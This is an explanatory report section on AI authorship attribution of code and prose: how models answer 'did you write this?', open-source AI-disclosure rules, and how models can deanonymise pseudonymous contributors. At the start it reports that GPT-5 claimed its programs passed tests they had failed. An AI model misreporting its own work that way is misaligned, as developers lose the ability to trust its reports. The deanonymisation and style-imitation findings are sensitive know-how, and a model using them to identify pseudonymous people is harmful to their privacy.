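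The strongest evidence that a model is lenient towards its own programs still comes from the study by Pombal and colleagues, in which GPT-5 tended to say that its programs had passed tests they had failed. Running the tests would catch such errors, whatever their cause.

### Answering "did you write this?"

Suppose a developer opens `parser.py`, which the model wrote in a colleague's session, and asks the model whether it wrote the file. Answering "no" would be wrong. A model that always answered "no" would be right about most files in most repositories, but only because it wrote few of them. The developer would learn nothing from that answer, and may take it as confirmation that a person wrote the code.

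A confident "yes" based on style is no better supported. In Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, the models' yes-or-no answers were at best slightly better than chance. Current models may do better, but when tested on prose, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from Chinese companies. Desai and colleagues note that this is consistent with reports that the companies trained their models on Claude's output. If the same happens with code, Claude could confidently say it wrote a file that Kimi wrote.

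Giving a reason does not make a judgement of style reliable, because the reason may be a stereotype. In one of Barkhordar and Thapa's naming tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was shown one solution by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and had to pick out Claude's. It was right 7.8% of the time. It usually attributed the documented solution to Claude, which would have been a sensible guess for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not for Opus. It could have justified these wrong answers with a fluent explanation of how Claude documents its code.

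The results best support an answer in which the model separates the evidence from records from the evidence from style and explains the limits of each. If the commit history names Claude, the model could reply: "I have no memory of earlier sessions. The commit that added this file lists Claude as a co-author, so a Claude model probably wrote part of it, but I can't tell which version or which lines." The developer can check that commit. Without any records, the model should say that it can't tell whether it wrote the code, and that any resemblance to its usual style is weak evidence.

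A stated probability would be more useful than "yes" or "no" if it were accurate. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the person who wrote a text, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right. On the public texts, its average confidence was 17% but its accuracy was 27%, so it was underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence of the five models they tested but did very poorly.

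A developer therefore needs to know how a particular model's stated confidence compares with its accuracy on code whose authorship is known. The one-word answers in Barkhordar and Thapa's study don't allow this comparison for code.

### Disclosure of AI help

Some open-source projects require contributors to disclose whether they used AI. According to the research summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these policies generally allow AI help but demand human involvement and accountability. Projects that adopted them saw more disclosure and more extensive discussion in reviews, although this correlation doesn't show that the policies caused either change.

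These rules depend on the contributor, who knows how the code was produced. A model that reads only the finished code has to infer this from style, which does not show whether someone broke a rule. A contributor may have had AI plan a change and then typed every line themselves, or may have accepted a few lines of autocompletion that match the style of the file. Another contributor may write long docstrings and tidy comments without AI.

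A maintainer would also need to know whether any AI contributed to a change, and a model's judgement about its own authorship answers only part of that. Even if Claude's answer that it didn't write a change is correct, GPT-5 could have written it. If few contributors break the rule, most of the violations a judge reports could be false, as most of Grok's claims were in the invented repository.

Records that name an agent are better evidence, but they can be missing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb began with 4.6 million pull requests that showed some sign of an agent. In 38% of them, they found no reliable signature in the text or the account name. For nearly all of these, the only sign was a branch name, such as one starting with `codex/`, which any user can choose. Maintainers can also erase a signature by accident when they combine several commits into one (a squash merge), which may drop the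 co-author trailers.

If a model flags a change as possibly AI-written, a maintainer could still reasonably ask how the contributor made it. Whether the contributor can explain and defend the code is also closer to the purpose of the rules on human involvement and accountability. The flag alone would be poor grounds for rejecting the change or accusing the contributor of hiding AI use.

### The anonymity of human contributors

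Recognition could also expose people who contribute under a pseudonym. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the account behind a single Reddit comment, without a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. Fable 5.2 was right for 31% of comments overall. Its accuracy was 79% in r/cpp (a C++ forum), 50% in r/ProgrammingLanguages and 13% in r/AskAnthropology.

These comments are prose about programming, not code. The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because doing so helps models to code. If so, people who discuss software in public may be easier to identify than people who discuss other subjects.

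The risk falls mostly on people who write a great deal. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which Claude Opus 4.7 named the technology writer Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word snippets but could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

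Some of this accuracy comes from what people write about. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent research papers on language technology and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given only five topic keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it was right for 76%. Peer reviewers were also easier to identify when they cited their own work. Fable 5.2 named 80% of those reviewers and 17% of the rest.

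A pull request can contain the same kinds of clues, because its description and discussion are prose and may mention the contributor's other projects. Desai and colleagues did not test whether a model could name a person from the code alone. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues built a classifier that could, but they trained it on labelled samples from each programmer.

Rewriting a text only partly hides who wrote it. When Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased the Reddit comments to disguise their authors' style, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. On research papers it fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, probably because the paraphrases kept the subject matter. Deleting old posts does not help against existing models, which have already been trained on them.

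A coding tool may also identify its user from account details, without recognising any style. In an early run, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The researchers therefore ran nearly all their tests through a direct connection to the models, which kept account details out of the context. A test of whether a coding agent recognises a developer's code would need the same precaution.

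Someone can also imitate a style that a model knows. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of several hundred Reddit accounts and a forum for each, had it write two comments in each user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 accounts where Opus had rated itself familiar with the user and identified their real comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the real user. A model could therefore confidently identify a contributor who had nothing to do with the text.
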